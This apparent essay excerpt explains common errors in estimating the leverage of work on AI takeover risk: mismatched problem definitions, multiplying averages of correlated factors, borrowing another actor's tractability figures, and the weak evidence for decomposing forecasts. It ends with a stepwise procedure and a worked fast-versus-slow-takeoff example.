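An estimate made with the three-ratio framework is reliable only if importance, tractability and neglectedness all describe the same problem. People often judge the importance of a whole problem but count only the existing work in their own field. For example, someone might value better decisions in every major institution but count only the people who describe their work as "improving institutional decision-making", which would leave out most of the auditors, civil servants and managers who are already trying to improve those decisions.

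The estimate for fast takeoff could contain the same mistake. Suppose the 10 units of effort under way include only projects explicitly about fast takeoff, and another 40 units, on computer security and general alignment research, would also help if a fast takeoff happened. One more unit would then increase effort by 2% rather than 10%. If each 1% increase in effort still solves the same share of the problem, leverage falls from 0.1 to 0.02.

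Comparing spending in only one country or year can also mislead. Suppose Americans spend $100 million on one problem and $10 million on another, while the rest of the world spends $50 million on the first and $90 million on the second. Judged by American spending alone, the second problem looks ten times as neglected. Worldwide, the totals are $150 million and $100 million, so it is only 1.5 times as neglected. Past spending may matter too, because others may already have tried the obvious approaches. For a future problem, the work people will do before it arrives may also matter.

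One researcher who uses the framework describes how a broader definition can raise a problem's score without changing the work. In the example, someone starts with a project to detect deception in AI systems and redefines the problem as making sure humanity uses the whole galaxy's resources well, which would be a thousand times as valuable to solve. Hardly anyone works on the added parts, so neglectedness stays about the same. The person knows the broader problem must be less tractable, but having read Kwa's argument that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of 100, they divide tractability by 100. The score rises tenfold, although the money would still pay for the same experiments.

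The correct adjustment is to divide tractability by 1,000, because the experiments do as much good as before and the problem is now a thousand times larger. Kwa's range doesn't apply here because it assumes that extra resources could go wherever they would help. This money can pay only for experiments on deception, which would do nothing for most of the broader problem.

A method may have a limited effect even on a well-defined problem. For example, technical research might remove at most 30% of the risk in a scenario, because the rest comes from people choosing to misuse AI. If doubling the research solves 10% of the part it can reach, it solves 3% of the whole. A planner can avoid applying the 10% to the whole risk by defining the problem around the work they might fund and valuing only what that work could achieve.

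### Multiplying averages

People are often unsure about both stakes and tractability. Multiplying the two averages gives the wrong answer if stakes and tractability tend to vary together.

Suppose a scenario is equally likely to have stakes of 100 and a tractability of 0, or stakes of 10 and a tractability of 10 percentage points. The average stakes are 55 and the average tractability is 5 points, giving a product of 275. The true average is:

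(100 × 0 + 10 × 10) / 2 = 50

After dividing by 100 to convert from percentage points, the leverage is 0.5. Multiplying the averages gives 2.75, more than five times the correct figure, because effort makes a difference only where less is at stake.

MacAskill and colleagues state the general rule: the expectation of a product is not usually equal to the product of expectations. The difference between them is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

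average of (stakes × tractability) = average stakes × average tractability + covariance

In the example, the covariance is −225, so the true average is 275 − 225 = 50. If high stakes went with high tractability, multiplying the averages would give a figure that is too low. With equal chances of (100, 10) and (10, 0), the true average is 500, but the product of the averages is still 275.

Averaging the stakes only over the cases where effort changes something also gives the right answer. In the example, all the tractability is in the case with stakes of 10. The correct stakes are therefore 10, not 55, and multiplying them by the average tractability of 5 gives 50. For the same reason, the stakes of preventing a catastrophe have to reflect the futures that people actually save.

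MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with something that would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. It would have existed in the second and third periods anyway, and an event makes it exist in the first and fourth as well. The event adds 1 + 8 = 9 units. Multiplying the number of added periods by the average value of the original two gives 6, and using the average of all four gives 7.5. The right average is that of the two added periods, 4.5.

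Stakes and tractability could well be related in AI risk. A faster takeoff might leave less time to repair mistakes, which raises the stakes, and less time to influence events, which lowers tractability. Suppose a project in the two-scenario example adds 0.1 points in fast takeoff and 0.3 in slow takeoff. Averaging stakes and tractability separately over both scenarios and then multiplying gives an expected impact of 0.173, which is only about 11% above the correct total of 0.156. But the same method could be wrong by a factor of five or more if one scenario were hopeless with enormous stakes and the other manageable with low stakes.

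### Using someone else's figure

Whether short timelines have more leverage than long ones depends on who is acting. Forethought reaches different conclusions for experienced researchers and for funders because the two groups have different opportunities to reduce risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of an experienced researcher's work would reduce takeover risk by 0.02 percentage points on the 2027 timeline and 0.01 points on the 2035 timeline. A million dollars from a funder would reduce it by 0.001 points on the 2027 timeline and 0.003 points on the 2035 timeline. Suppose also that preventing takeover is worth 1 on the 2027 timeline and 1.4 on the 2035 timeline.

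| | Risk reduction × stakes, 2027 | Risk reduction × stakes, 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced researcher | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| Funder | 0.001 | 0.0042 |

The researcher has about 1.4 times as much leverage in 2027 as in 2035. A funder who used the researcher's ratio would choose 2027 and, if the two timelines are equally likely, would do less than a quarter of the good they could have done with the same money.

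The funder can still use the researcher's estimate of the stakes. The value of a future without takeover doesn't depend on who is trying to prevent takeover, though people with different values may disagree about it. Tractability does depend on who is acting, and often on their skills. If ten machine-learning engineers are already working on a problem, there may be plenty left for a lawyer to do, even if an eleventh engineer would add little.

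A person's leverage figure can also go out of date, because tractability on the 2027 timeline falls as that year approaches, even if the stakes stay the same.

### When one figure is enough

Only expected impact matters when choosing between options, so a planner who has the right value for every option can't choose better by knowing the factors behind it. Someone may also be able to judge an effect directly. A safety engineer might know from experience that one monitoring project would be twice as useful as another without being able to say how many percentage points of risk either would remove.

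Estimating each factor separately can also give a false impression of precision. If the estimates of stakes and tractability are both three times too high, their product is nine times too high. In the two-scenario example, work on slow takeoff has only 4.2 times the expected impact of work on fast takeoff, so a ninefold error in one scenario could reverse the ranking.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people questions such as how many car accidents happen in the United States each year. Some people estimated the answer directly, while others estimated several factors, which the researchers then multiplied together. The table shows how many times too high or too low the answers were on average for five of the ten questions.

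| Quantity | Error when people estimated the whole | Error when people estimated the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area of the United States | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Estimating the parts gave better answers to five of the six questions about numbers with seven or more digits, but worse answers to three of the four about smaller numbers. The estimates for immigrants got much worse because people disagreed about each factor as much as they had about the total. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting a problem helps if the whole is hard to judge, the parts are easier, and errors in the parts don't tend to go in the same direction. If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

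The effect of a million dollars on the chance of an AI takeover is hard to judge, because it may be a few parts in a million and people have little feel for numbers that small. This favours estimating the factors separately. But the experiment used only questions with known answers, and neither the value of the long-term future nor tractability is obviously easier to estimate than the value of a research project.

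The wider evidence that splitting a forecast into parts improves it is thin. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 review that found few studies comparing split forecasts with forecasts of the whole. The reviewers warned that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar or more complicated, or if answering more questions tires people. Most of the studies that found a benefit were about extending trends in data, such as sales figures, which is quite different from multiplying probabilities. A commenter adds that splitting a question makes people think about it longer, so any improvement might come from the extra effort.

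Separate estimates can at least expose contradictions. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), Gomez, Rios and colleagues asked 96 people about three decisions, including whether the British prime minister Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants first gave the probability that she would. They then estimated how likely she was to succeed if she did, and how confident of success she would need to be before trying. About 30% of the first answers conflicted with the later ones. For example, someone might have thought an election likely but put May's chance of success below the level she would need to call one. When participants could revise their first answers, they removed only a few of these conflicts.

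A planner may think fast takeoff is the best target even though their own estimates favour slow takeoff. The planner may have left something out of the calculation, or may be more frightened of fast takeoff. Comparing the two judgements doesn't show which is wrong, but it gives the planner a reason to find out.

A single figure is enough when one person is comparing ways to use the same resource in the same scenario. Probability and stakes are then the same for every option, so the person can rank the options by tractability without putting a number on it. A direct estimate of the whole effect is also enough for a decision that nobody will need to revisit, if one option is so far ahead that no plausible error would change the choice. Probability, stakes and tractability are worth recording separately if new evidence is likely to arrive or other people will use the result. They are also needed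 for work that changes how likely each scenario is, because the value of that work depends on how good both outcomes of a scenario are.

### A procedure for keeping the factors apart

Planners can avoid most of these mistakes by working through the estimate in a fixed order:

1. Specify who is acting, what resource they are using and when.
2. Define success and failure in each scenario, and value them on one scale.
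3. If a scenario contains versions with very different stakes and tractability, divide it into separate scenarios.
4. Estimate how many percentage points one more unit of effort adds to the chance of success in each scenario. Don't adjust the answer again for neglectedness or for a high risk of failure.
5. Multiply within each scenario, add the results for work that helps in several, and include any effect on how likely each scenario is.
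6. Compare the result with a direct judgement of the whole, and work out how far each factor would have to change to reverse the decision.

A researcher has one unit of effort to spend in the coming year and is choosing between the two takeoff scenarios. At the third step, the researcher notices that a fast takeoff could last days or months, and considers the two equally likely. Success is worth 100 in both cases. Failure is worth −40 if takeoff lasts days, because nobody has time to save anything, and 40 if it lasts months. A unit of effort doesn't change the chance of success if takeoff lasts days, but adds 0.2 points to it if takeoff lasts months. Averaged over the two cases, the stakes are still 100 and tractability is still 0.1 points.

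The table also includes the head of safety at a leading AI company, who could do far more during a takeoff lasting months. For simplicity, neither person's work changes how likely each scenario is.

| | Fast takeoff, days | Fast takeoff, months | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| Stakes | 140 | 60 | 60 |
| Tractability for the researcher (percentage points) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
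| Expected impact for the researcher | 0 | 0.018 | 0.126 |
| Tractability for the head of safety (percentage points) | 0 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Expected impact for the head of safety | 0 | 0.18 | 0.126 |

For the researcher, work on fast takeoff now has an expected impact of 0.018 instead of 0.03, because the higher stakes are in the version that nobody can influence. Work on slow takeoff has seven times that impact. Fast takeoff would be the better target only if a unit of the researcher's effort added more than 1.4 points to the chance of success in a takeoff lasting months. The head of safety can use the same probabilities and stakes but should work on fast takeoff, because a unit of their effort adds 2 points to that chance.
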